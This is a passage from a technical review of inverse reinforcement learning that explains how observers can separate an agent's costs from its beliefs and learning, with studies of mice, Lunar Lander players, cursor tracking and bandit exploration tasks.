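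Reading Alice's mind would help only if we knew what we were reading. Even if her brain ran a program with a variable called "chance of winning", we would have to check that the variable represented that. Measurements of real brains are also hard to interpret. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from the spontaneous movements of mice and compares them with dopamine levels in the animals' brains. The correlation was around 0.3, which is some evidence that the inferred rewards correspond to something in the mouse. But dopamine responds to how much better an outcome is than the animal expected, so it reflects beliefs as well as rewards.

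### What economists assume

Economists face the same ambiguity whenever they infer preferences from a sequence of choices. If there are ten situations and two actions, a policy consists of only ten probabilities, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it contain 211 unknown numbers. Economists can reduce the number of unknowns only by making assumptions about some of them.

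Beliefs account for 200 of the unknowns. Assuming rational expectations removes them, because the agent's beliefs then equal the true transition probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. The observer can't assume this of a learner, at least early in the record. Some newer methods use the recorded transitions directly instead of estimating transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations.

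Economists often assume a value for the discount factor too. But Rawat and Rust, citing Yao and colleagues, report that watching experts who plan over different horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Visitors with different departure dates are useful for a similar reason.

Only the rewards are then unknown. If the observer knows the reward of one action in every situation, there are as many unknown rewards as choice probabilities, and he can calculate them exactly. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gives up gets a reward of zero from then on. With that assumption, they could infer the value of reading each episode from when people stopped.

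A wrong assumption about the known action wouldn't make the model fit worse, because the other rewards adjust to compensate, but it could make predictions about new circumstances wrong. Experiments are a better check than fit. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave. Even so, they conclude that the assumptions are generally strong and hard to verify. They also say there is relatively little work on whether people fall short of the best choice because they can't work it out or because their beliefs are wrong.

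### Starting from known rewards

An observer who already knows what people want can sometimes reverse the problem and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the directions in which players serve then reveal how they think each direction affects their chances. Anderson and colleagues argue that the players' mistakes come from distorted beliefs.

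The observer could do something similar with the visitor by paying her so much for each minute she saves that a mild dislike of the alley no longer matters. If the main road takes 5 minutes and she is staying three days, she will try the alley when she thinks it has a 0.4 chance of being fast, but not when she thinks the chance is 0.262. Once he has learned about her beliefs this way, he can infer her dislike from what visitors like her do when nobody pays them.

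Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They first watch a person do tasks with known rewards and work out which beliefs about the effects of actions would make the person's choices most probable. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer rewards in new tasks. Both steps assume that the person's choices are Boltzmann-rational.

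One known task usually isn't enough to work out what a person believes her actions do. If she always walks towards the same target, the observer could conclude that she thinks every action leads straight to it. When she has several targets, the same beliefs have to explain all her routes, which rules out that conclusion. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person had only mixed up the buttons, so that the effect she expects from each action is the real effect of some action. This helped when the simulated person had mixed them up in the same way everywhere, but not consistently when the confusion varied from place to place.

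In a test of the whole method, a simulated person moved around a grid of 49 squares using buttons that didn't do what she thought they did. An observer who assumed she knew what the buttons did inferred the wrong rewards, while one who had first learned her beliefs from known tasks inferred accurate ones. Estimating rewards and beliefs together from the same behaviour did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. We should expect this if either a strange belief or a strange desire can explain the same action.

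Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and behaved as though gravity were weaker than it was. Reddy and colleagues searched for the version of the game's physics that would make this play closest to optimal, and found one in which the game runs more slowly. They used it to build an assistant that calculates where the player's action would take the craft in the slower game, then chooses the action that comes closest to producing that result in the real game.

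Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. With the assistant, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 without the assistant to 5.25 with it, on a seven-point scale.

The assistant clearly helped, but this is weaker evidence that players had false beliefs about the physics. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly would also play as though the game were slower, and an assistant that steadied the craft would help that person too. Reddy and colleagues compared their assistant only with no assistance, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from modelling beliefs. They acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because planning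 with the real one is too hard. They also tested the inference of unknown rewards only in simulation.

The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, which is a problem if she is still learning. The assumption may have been roughly true of these players, who practised first and, when they played without help, tended to disagree that they had improved over time. A learner's beliefs could change between the known tasks and the ones the observer is interested in, and she could learn from the known tasks themselves. The observer could mix the two kinds of task and estimate her beliefs repeatedly, but he would need enough data from each period.

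### Goals that change

An observer who lets costs vary over time can explain any change in behaviour without mentioning learning. The explanation might be that the visitor liked the alley on Monday but no longer did by Tuesday, or that the puck player got fitter. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual ambiguity can then recur at every step, and proposes reducing it by assuming, for example, that rewards switch as rarely as possible.

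In animals, though, goals certainly do change. A mouse that has just drunk its fill doesn't want water as much as it did before. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), represent this with a small number of goal maps, each of which gives every place a fixed reward. The reward for being at place s at time t is

r(s, t) = Σ wₖ(t) × mapₖ(s)

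where wₖ(t) is the weight of map k at that time. A thirsty mouse might have a high weight on a map that rewards only the water spout, and later a high weight on one that rewards only its home. The method assumes that the weights drift slowly. In a simulated grid with 25 squares, 50 time steps and two maps, this structure reduces the number of unknowns from 1,250 to 150, and the method recovered both the maps and the changing weights accurately.

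Ashwood and colleagues then applied the method to recordings of two groups of ten real mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. For the thirsty mice, which could find water at one end point, the method produced a "water" map and a "home" map. For the mice that were not thirsty, it produced a map that Ashwood and colleagues interpreted as showing a desire to explore.

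The method assumes that the mice know the maze, since it calculates the value of each move from the true layout. But a mouse that wanted only water and didn't know where to find it would also wander at first and then settle into a direct route. The method could represent this as a fading desire to explore and a growing desire for water, even though the mouse's goals never changed.

Some experiments would distinguish learning from changing goals. If we let a mouse drink before it enters a maze it knows well, any change in its route must come from its goals, because it has learned nothing new about the maze. If we move the water without changing the mouse's thirst, a learner should start searching again when it finds the old place dry. A mouse that happens to find water early should also stop searching early if it was searching to learn, whereas we would have no particular reason to expect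 a drift in its goals to follow its discoveries.

Curiosity is harder to rule out, because a curious mouse may also lose interest in places it has already seen. The best test may be to open a new passage that the mouse has good reason to know can't lead to water. A mouse that explores only to find water should ignore the passage, while a curious one should look inside.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets an animal's goals switch abruptly instead of drifting. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) also let the animal's choices and rewards depend on its past, and report that this describes animal behaviour better than models without that dependence. This shows that history matters, but not that the animal is learning, because a mouse could alternate left and right turns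 out of habit, with each turn depending on the last, without learning anything.

### Impatience or risk

Learning can look like a change in patience. Someone may plan to wait for $110 in 31 days instead of $100 in 30, but take the $100 on the thirtieth day. Evans and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) builds on an older explanation, that people are unsure how risky it is to wait.

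Suppose there is a constant risk, at an unknown rate λ per day, that the money will become unavailable. If the person's belief about λ is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the expected probability that the money is still available after t days is

1 / (1 + t/b)ᵃ

When a is 1, this is the hyperbolic formula that Evans and colleagues used, with k = 1/b. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) credits this result to Sozou (1998) and notes that other beliefs about the risk produce other discount curves. Someone who is certain of λ discounts exponentially, so their choice between two sums a day apart doesn't depend on how far off the sums are.

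If the money is still there after t days, the person revises the expected risk down to

a / (b + t)

With a and b both equal to 1, the expected risk falls from 1 per day to about 0.03 after 30 days. On the first day, the person who is unsure of the risk makes exactly the same choices as an inconsistent person with k = 1. On the thirtieth day, the inconsistent person takes the $100, but the person who was unsure waits as planned, because she now thinks there is a 97 per cent chance that the money will last another day, which makes $110 tomorrow worth about $107 to her.

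An observer therefore needs to see both which plans people make and whether they keep them. Breaking a plan when nothing has gone wrong is evidence of inconsistency. If people grow more patient after waiting safely and less patient after losing something, that is evidence that they are learning about risk. The observer could also put the money in a locked account that both people trust. The person who was worried about risk should then immediately choose to wait for the larger sum, but the guarantee gives the inconsistent person no reason to change her mind.

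A person's best policy therefore depends on how long she has already waited, even though her rewards stay the same. Schultheis and colleagues derive an equation for that policy and show how to use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the discount function from a sequence of decisions. They tested the method on two simulated problems, so they have not yet shown whether real people's impatience comes from beliefs about risk.

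## Making the inference work in larger tasks

The visitor can hold only three beliefs about the alley (unsure, fast or slow), so an observer can work out her best choices by hand. Most learners have more to find out, and the number of beliefs they could reach grows so quickly that the observer soon has to approximate. An approximation that saves time may also leave out the learner's reasons for exploring.

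### How quickly beliefs multiply

Suppose every arm of a bandit either succeeds or fails. The learner keeps two counts for each arm, and the number of different records she could have after n pulls of K arms is

(n + 2K − 1)! / (n! × (2K − 1)!)

For two arms and ten pulls, this number is 286. For ten arms and 50 pulls, it is about 4.6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer listing a billion of them per second would take about a year and a half.

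The learner passes through only about 50 of these beliefs. But the value of her first pull depends on what she would do after every possible series of results, so the observer also has to consider results she never saw. With several states, the count can grow even faster. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, if any state can follow any other, the number of hyper-states grows like |S|ᵗ, where |S| is the number of states and t is the number of steps. Five states and ten steps give nearly ten million hyper-states.

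The observer also has to repeat the planning for each candidate cost function. In a large problem, he usually has only enough computing power to plan from one starting belief at a time, so he can no longer reuse one solution for all of them. Ten cost functions and ten starting beliefs then require 100 solutions instead of ten.

There is probably no fast method for planning that works in every POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most researchers believe such problems can take exponentially long to solve. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps, no program can determine in every case whether some policy does better than a given threshold.

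These results concern the worst case, and some problems are much easier. An observer can calculate the Gittins index for each arm separately, and an arm can have only 1,326 pairs of success and failure counts within 50 pulls. A fixed cost of c per pull lowers an arm's index by exactly c, so the observer can use one table of indices for every candidate cost. But the index identifies the best arm to pull only if rewards are discounted, continue indefinitely, and reveal nothing about other arms. It also doesn't measure how much worse the other choices are, which the observer needs to know if the learner makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes.

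### Where the work comes from

Inference is harder in larger tasks partly because there are more hidden quantities. If the learner must learn ten numbers, even a normal distribution over them needs ten means and 55 variances and covariances, and a belief with several peaks needs more.

Having many actions or many time steps adds to the work in a different way. With two actions and two possible outcomes, there are about a million different histories of ten steps. In the two-armed bandit, these reduce to 286 records because the order of the pulls doesn't matter. When someone moves her hand through space, hardly any two histories lead to exactly the same belief, so the observer can't combine them like this.

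The cost function may also have many unknown parameters. If the observer tries ten values for each, four parameters give 10,000 candidates and eight give 100 million. He can avoid testing every candidate by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in the direction that makes the record more probable. This requires a likelihood whose slope he can calculate, and he may still get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

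### Replacing curves with straight lines

Planning is much easier if the environment is linear, the costs are quadratic and all the noise is normally distributed. Few real tasks are like this, but most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short enough distance. Straub and Koeppl use this fact to estimate an agent's costs and sensory noise together. Their observer sees how the agent moves, but not what it perceives or the control signals it sends to its muscles. The observer calculates an approximate likelihood for each candidate set of costs and noise levels.

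1. Approximate the task by a linear one around the recorded movement. A planner would normally have to guess a path, improve it and repeat, but the observer already knows the path. He fills in the missing control signals with those that come closest to reproducing each recorded step without noise.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the control rule, which makes each action depend linearly on the agent's best estimate of the state.
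3. Work forwards to find how each new observation changes that estimate.
4. Go through the record while keeping a normal distribution over what the agent's estimate might be. At each step, predict the next state, note how probable the recorded one was, and use it to revise the distribution.
5. Multiply the probabilities together, adjust the costs and noise levels to increase the result, and repeat until it stops rising.

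Step 4 replaces the sum over every history the agent might have experienced. Suppose a woman is walking towards a door in fog, and each move covers half the distance she thinks remains. An observer's distribution over her estimate has a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. Each move also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. He therefore expects her to move 5 metres, give or take about 1.1. If she moves 6 metres, she probably thought the door was further away, so he revises the mean to 11.6 metres and the standard deviation to 0.9 metres.

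Straub and Koeppl tested the method on four simulated tasks, using 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 movements per set. They compared it with a method that assumes the agent can see the state perfectly. In the arm task, for example, the observer estimated the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, and the amounts of noise in the agent's movements and senses.

| Task | Median relative error | Error of comparison method | Average computing time |
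|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 | 140 seconds |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 | 64 seconds |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 | 31 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 0.41 | 3.82 | 115 seconds |

These errors occurred under favourable conditions, since the observer knew how the agents planned and the form of their costs and noise. Even so, half the estimates in the cart task were off by more than about 40%.

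### Whether the straight-line agent values information

In the standard linear-quadratic problem, uncertainty doesn't affect the best action, so an agent that plans with a linear approximation might have no reason to explore. Straub and Koeppl examined this with a task where an agent must reach a target in a room with one light. The agent sees its own position less accurately the further it is from the light, so visiting the light first may help.

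In simulations, one linearised controller planned as if it could always observe the state, and it went to the light only when it was given a preference for light. A second controller took account of how uncertain it expected to be along its path, and it went to the light even without that preference. A linearised controller can therefore account for the value of information, but only if its plan includes expected uncertainty. Even then, its action at each moment depends only on its best estimate of the state, so it can't respond to unexpectedly high uncertainty by looking again.

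In one example, the observer watched 100 trajectories of an agent that valued information but had no liking for light. The new method correctly attributed the agent's detour to poor vision, while the comparison method inferred a liking for that part of the room. In a larger test with 100 sets of parameters, the new method estimated the agent's perceptual noise much better, but the two methods were about equally good at estimating its liking for light, and the comparison method estimated the target's position more consistently. The one successful example is therefore weak evidence that the new method can generally distinguish a liking for light from a need for information.

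This agent was also uncertain only about its own location. The puck player instead has to learn a fixed fact, and she learns more about it by pushing harder. In an ordinary linear approximation around one planned push, she learns the same amount whether she pushes slightly harder or softer. The approximation would remove her reason to make an exploratory push, so an observer who relied on it might infer that she likes pushing hard.

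Beliefs with two peaks are another problem. The visitor thinks the alley takes either 2 minutes or 9, but a normal distribution with the same mean would make 6.2 minutes the most likely time, which she knows is impossible. Straub and Koeppl expect their method to be inaccurate for such beliefs. They also doubt that it would work with many parameters, because the search could get stuck and different combinations of parameters could explain the same behaviour.

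### Training one policy for every candidate

An observer can train a single policy that takes a candidate's parameters as an input, instead of solving a new planning problem for each candidate. Training is slow, but afterward the observer can find out almost immediately what any candidate would do.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) developed this idea in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. Earlier work by Wu, Schrater and Pitkow had divided an animal's possible beliefs into a finite list. They explain that such lists quickly require too much computation as tasks get larger. Their method uses a neural network that takes a belief and a set of parameters and chooses an action. The parameters describe the agent's rewards and how it thinks the environment works. Training repeatedly draws parameters at random, simulates an agent with them, and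 adjusts the network to increase the reward that agent expects. The observer then searches for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable.

They tested this on a virtual-reality task in which a "firefly" flashes briefly and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. In the simplest version, the agent moves along a line and gets no information about its movement. Its belief about its position relative to the target is a normal distribution, which changes as follows:

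new mean = old mean + gain × action

new variance = old variance + movement noise

In the one-dimensional version, the agent can go left, right or stop, and it usually goes towards the target unless the target is too far away to be worth the effort. The gain is how far the agent thinks each action carries it. In the two-dimensional version, the agent steers continuously and gets noisy information about its own motion. For simulated agents in both versions, the estimated parameters matched the true ones about as well as the limited data allowed. In the two-dimensional example that Daptardar and colleagues show, the reconstructed beliefs were also close to the agent's own.

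The observer doesn't know exactly what the agent saw, so Daptardar and colleagues assume that it saw whatever was most probable given the true state. This takes much less computation than averaging over everything it might have seen, but it means that the observer can't attribute a strange action to a misperception. He would have to treat the long step taken by the woman in the fog as an error of movement or a sign of different costs. Kwon and colleagues published a later version in 2020. Straub and Koeppl say that it requires known control signals and a stationary, deterministic policy. A visitor whose willingness to explore depends on her departure date would have a stationary policy only if the state included the number of days left.

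A trained policy is also only approximately optimal. If the network explores too little for certain parameters, the observer will expect a real learner to explore less than she does, and may conclude that she likes an option she is only trying out. He should therefore compare the network's actions with the optimal ones in problems small enough to solve exactly.

The firefly agents learn where they are but not how the controls work. An agent with the wrong idea of how far an action moves it never corrects that idea. The same type of training could cover a learner who revises such ideas if the network also took her counts as an input, but the network would then have to perform well over a much larger range of beliefs.

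### Neural networks for single decisions

When each trial involves only one decision, this approach can be very fast. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. The person sees the distance imperfectly, combines what she sees with what she expects, and chooses how hard to throw. Her throw then varies at random. For most cost functions, no formula gives her best choice.

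Their network takes the person's parameters and her perception of the distance, and outputs an action. They train it to minimise the cost that the person would expect from each action, so they don't need to work out the correct answers beforehand. Training took ten minutes, and the observer could then draw 20,000 samples from the posterior for a typical data set of 60 trials in about ten seconds, which requires computing at least 1.2 million actions with the network. In 100 simulated data sets with a cost function that does have an exact solution, using the network recovered the parameters as accurately as using the exact solution.

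This speed makes it practical to check which parameters the data can separate. A person may throw short because she expects targets to be close, or because she particularly dislikes throwing too far. When Straub and colleagues gave the observer one of these facts, the estimate of the other improved. In another simulation, the observer had to separate the person's expectations from the cost of effort. The estimates were more precise with 45 trials at each of two levels of visual blur than with 90 trials at a single level. Blurring the target makes the person rely more on her expectations but doesn't change her costs.

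Fast inference can't compensate for uninformative data. In a real puck-sliding task, one person's throws didn't show which of seven cost functions was best. In a task where people had to press with a given force, the prior that the method inferred for one person depended heavily on the assumed cost function. The method also assumes that people treat every trial as a separate decision, so it can't represent someone who tries a strange throw to learn from it.

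### Simulating some of the learner's futures

If the learner does plan ahead to learn, the observer can save work by simulating only some of the futures she might consider. Searching every possible outcome takes computation that grows like |S|ᵈ, where |S| is the number of states and d is how many steps ahead she plans. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe sparse sampling, which considers only a fixed number of random outcomes after each action. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with d. With four actions, five sampled outcomes per action and six steps, there are 64 million branches.

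Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, grows a search tree more selectively. Each simulation draws one possible world from the learner's current belief and uses it throughout. The search concentrates on promising actions, but an exploration bonus makes it try neglected ones too.

This planner can value information even though it never updates the belief during a simulation, because it keeps separate results for each history. If the visitor runs 1,000 simulations that begin with the alley, the alley will be fast in about 400 of them, and only those can reach the branch that begins "the alley took 2 minutes". The planner can therefore learn a different best action for each branch, and its average for a ten-day stay is about 40.4 minutes, the same as in the exact calculation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the method converges to the Bayes-optimal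 policy as the number of simulations grows.

These averages contain random error. For a three-day stay, trying the alley saves the visitor an expected 1.2 minutes, so she tries it with probability 0.77 if she chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1. If the observer estimates the alley's value from 100 simulations, a typical error is about 0.6 minutes, which could make his estimate of that probability as low as 0.64 or as high as 0.86. Halving the error takes four times as many simulations, and he needs such estimates at every choice for every candidate. If he runs too few simulations, random error could determine which costs seem most probable.

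A rule that takes less computation, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute to Dearden and colleagues, adds to each action's expected value the most that the learner could expect to gain from learning its true value. In the two-pull problem, a learner following this rule tries the unknown arm when c is below about 0.086, whereas a Bayes-adaptive planner would try it only when c is below 0.056. The rule overestimates the value of the information because one pull doesn't reveal the arm's exact success rate. An observer who used the rule to model a planner who never makes mistakes would therefore think that a first pull of the unknown arm was consistent with more dislike than it really is.

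The observer can also reduce the number of hidden quantities by assuming that some of them are equal. Suppose two manufacturers made the ten arms, and all the arms from one manufacturer have the same success rate. After 50 pulls, the learner can have only 23,426 possible beliefs, compared with 4.6 × 10¹⁶ without this assumption. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that a method called BFS3 used assumptions of this kind to plan in problems with up to 10¹⁶ states. An observer who makes such an assumption also assumes that the learner shares it. If she doesn't know who made the arms, he will wrongly expect a failure on one arm to make her less willing to pull the others from the same manufacturer.

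### Following plans a few steps at a time

The methods so far try to model an agent who plans well. A person may not look very far ahead, and an observer who assumes this can do less computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on effort, follows the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The limit varies randomly from one search to the next.

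In sequential inverse plan search, the observer keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. He extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something it didn't anticipate, so he never has to plan for every possible state. Occasionally, he replaces unlikely guesses with copies or variations of likelier ones, and he may also bring back a goal he had dropped.

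This can explain failures that would be unlikely under a model of near-optimal choice. In one example, an agent wants a gem behind two locked doors and uses its only key on the first. It should have collected two other keys beforehand. The observer still infers the right gem, because opening the first door makes sense for an agent that hasn't planned past that door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which tried to calculate a complete policy for every goal. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, given three quarters of the agent's actions, and the average computing time per action.

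| Task | States | Goals | Partial plans | Complete policies | Seconds, partial plans | Seconds, complete policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | about 10⁵ | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | about 10⁵ | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Computer intrusion | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

Computing complete policies was faster and more accurate in the smallest task. In the largest, it did no better than picking one of the 20 goals at random, because the calculation was far from finished. A version given the states the agent would visit ranked the right goal first every time, so the poor result came from the difficulty of planning rather than a lack of evidence in the agent's actions.

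Despite the large number of states, the observer only had to infer which of a short list of goals the agent had, and the agent knew how its environment worked. To use the method on a learner, the observer would also have to include a starting belief in each guess. With the ten guesses per goal that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, 20 goals require 200 guesses. Ten possible starting beliefs for each goal would raise this to 2,000. The partial plans would also have to include actions that the learner takes only to gain information.

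### Learning to steer with nineteen joints

Another option is to give up planning with beliefs. In *Human Motor Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Tasks*, Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2024) studied people who wore a glove that recorded the movements of 19 finger joints. A computer translated these movements into cursor movements on a screen, using a rule that the participants didn't know. They had to work out how to move their fingers to bring the cursor to a series of targets.

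The rule has 38 unknown numbers because each joint can affect the cursor both horizontally and vertically. A normal distribution over all of them would need 779 means, variances and covariances. Kamboj and colleagues identified four basic hand movements, called synergies, from each person's free finger movements. They assumed that people combine these synergies, which leaves eight unknown numbers.

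The simulated learner doesn't have a distribution over even these eight. She has one estimate of each, and adjusts it by gradient steps that reduce the difference between the cursor movement she expected and the one she saw. More gradient steps, with random exploratory noise, adjust her finger movements to reduce

½ × (expected cursor velocity − desired cursor velocity)² + ½ × μ × (finger velocity)²

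where μ is her cost of effort. This is like the gradient learners whose rewards an observer can infer from their policy updates, except that she is also learning how her actions affect the cursor.

Kamboj and colleagues fitted the model to six people, who each made 480 movements. It reproduced how their accuracy improved and how their paths became straighter. The fitted values of μ ranged from 2.5 to 4.0, while the rate at which people learned the cursor rule varied more than a hundredfold. In simulations with limited practice, learners who used fewer synergies couldn't represent the rule exactly, but they ended up with a better estimate of it than learners who used all 19, because they had less to learn.

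This is a much larger learning problem than the visitor's or the puck player's, but we should be careful about treating μ as a measure of how much people dislike effort. With a single joint, the finger velocity that minimises the cost is

estimated effect × desired velocity / (estimated effect² + μ)

This is the puck player's formula with μ in place of the sum of uncertainty and effort cost, so a real player who was unsure of the rule would seem to have a higher μ. The model also treats all exploration as noise, so it doesn't distinguish finger movements made on purpose to see what they do from random ones. Kamboj and colleagues chose the parameters to match two measures of performance, the error at the end of each movement and the straightness of the path. A good match shows that the model can describe how people improve, but other combinations of effort, caution and noise might match equally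 well.

### How large the tasks have been

The largest tasks in which these methods recovered both an agent's costs and its uncertain beliefs had only a few dimensions, and all of them used simulated agents.

| Task | What the agent is unsure of | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching, 50 steps | the state of a two-joint arm | two costs and two noise levels |
| Room with a light, 50 steps | its position in two dimensions | a target, a liking for light and visual noise |
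| Two-dimensional firefly task | its position, heading and two speeds relative to the target | rewards, assumed controls and noise |

In each of these tasks, the agent tracks something that changes as it moves, whereas the visitor has to discover a fixed fact about its environment. The liver-transplant study involved learning about something fixed, and its observer inferred changing beliefs about eight weights at once. But the study's methods didn't require the agent to plan ahead to gather information, which is the part of the calculation that grows fastest.

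## Testing the inference on people and animals

Many of the observers in the previous sections could check their answers because a programmer had chosen the learner's costs, but nobody can look up how much avoiding an alley is worth to a real visitor. An observer therefore needs several tests to find out whether the inference works on people, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

1. **Recover known costs.** He simulates learners whose costs he has chosen, and checks that his method finds those costs from as much data as people will provide. A method that fails here won't work on people. Success shows only that the calculation works when the model is right.
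2. **Use the wrong learner.** He repeats the test with learners who don't follow the rule he assumes, as Giles and Chan did. This shows how a mistake about learning becomes a mistake about costs, but only for the mistakes he thought of trying.
3. **Predict unseen choices.** He fits a learning model and a stationary model to part of a real record, and compares their predictions for later choices or for other people. The better model may still be wrong.
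4. **Change the environment.** He predicts what people will do when a road closes or their stay gets longer. Wrong costs are more likely to fail here, but only if they imply different behaviour in the new setting.
5. **Ask about beliefs.** He compares the beliefs he inferred with what participants say they believed. People can misremember, and a question asked too early may draw attention to an alley they would have ignored. Animals can't answer, but an experimenter can control what they have seen.

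Good prediction doesn't prove that the inferred costs are right. Suppose the observer fits his models to the visitor's first five days and predicts her last five, when she takes the main road every time. She took the alley once in the first five days, so the stationary model gives each main-road trip a probability of 0.8, and all five a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A model in which she has learned that the alley is slow, with β at 1 per minute, gives all five 0.91. If he also assumes, wrongly, that she dislikes the alley as much as an extra minute of walking, the probability rises to 0.97. The wrong costs predict slightly better because she never takes the alley in those last five days, and the assumed dislike lowers the predicted chance that she will.

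People also describe their beliefs in sentences rather than probabilities. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), a language model translates such sentences into a formal language, and a second program then computes how well they fit the beliefs it infers from the person's actions.

### Following a blurred target

A woman tries to keep a mouse cursor on a blurred spot that wanders across a screen, but the cursor lags behind. She may see the spot poorly and need time to work out where it has gone, or she may find fast movements tiring.

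Suppose at each step she corrects her estimate of the spot's position by a fraction K of the difference between what she sees and what she expected. She then moves the cursor by a fraction L of the distance to where she thinks the spot is. If the spot jumps 10 centimetres, with K = 0.5 and L = 0.9, the cursor reaches 4.5, 7.2 and 8.6 centimetres on average over the next three steps. Swapping the values of K and L gives the same positions. Someone who sees badly and moves freely therefore lags just as much as someone who sees well and dislikes moving.

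The observer can distinguish poor vision from tiring movement by how much the cursor jitters, because poor vision adds errors that partly reach the hand. Unsteady hands also cause jitter, so it helps to vary the blur, which should change how well the person sees but not how tiring it is to move.

*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) used this approach to infer costs and perceptual uncertainty together. It compared four models of the person. The simplest includes only perception and treats the cursor as a direct report of where she thinks the spot is. The second adds random movement errors, the third adds a cost of effort, and the fourth adds the possibility that she is wrong about how the spot moves.

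The researchers first ran simulations with 200 sets of parameters. With two minutes of simulated tracking, the 95 per cent intervals for perceptual uncertainty ran, on average, from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. The researchers then simulated people with effort costs and fitted all four models to the data. Both models without an effort cost overestimated perceptual uncertainty, and the perception-only model overestimated it more. In every case, a statistical comparison of the models identified the one that had generated the data.

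The real data came from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which three people tracked spots of six widths and also took a conventional test of how well they could judge the position of the same spots. That test provides a check on the inferred perceptual uncertainty that doesn't depend on the tracking model. For the five clearest widths, the fullest model's estimates averaged 2.4 times the conventional measurements, compared with 3.5 times for the perception-only model. For the faintest spots, the ratios were 4.4 and 5.9.

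Including effort brought the estimates closer to the conventional measurements, but they were still far apart. Conventional tests also disagree with one another, so some gap is unsurprising. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have stopped trying to follow the faintest spots. Their study didn't measure effort costs independently, and their analysis assumes these costs are the same for every width. If that is wrong, the inferred costs could be wrong too.

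The fullest model explained all three people's tracking far better than the perception-only model did, even after a correction for its extra parameters. But tracking produces so much data that a comparison can strongly favour one model even when all the candidates are wrong. The spot moved at random, yet the fitted model implied that two of the three people expected it to keep drifting in one direction. The study has no separate measure of that belief.

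In a second data set, three people followed a target with a finger under five conditions, which varied in how erratically the target moved. Straub and Rothkopf fitted the models to four conditions and predicted the fifth, which is a modest version of changing the environment. The fullest model predicted best, although in the main comparison a model in which the person has accurate beliefs about the target fitted one of the three people better. In a third data set, one person, two monkeys and a marmoset followed moving patterns with their eyes, and the fullest model again did best.

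These results show that an observer can partly separate costs from sensory noise, but they don't involve the kind of learning that made the visitor try the alley. In these models, moving the cursor doesn't help the person see the target better, and their belief about how the target moves never changes.

### Exploring when more choices remain

The visitor had more reason to try the alley if she was staying longer. Wilson and colleagues introduced the horizon task in 2014 to test whether people explore more when they have more choices left. In each game, a person chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts she doesn't know. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* gives the standard deviation of the payouts around each average as 8 points. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the person then makes either one free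 choice or six.

In ordinary bandit experiments, people more often play the machine they prefer, so the one they know less about is usually also the one they think is worse. Dictating the plays lets the experimenter vary how much people know about a machine separately from how good they think it is.

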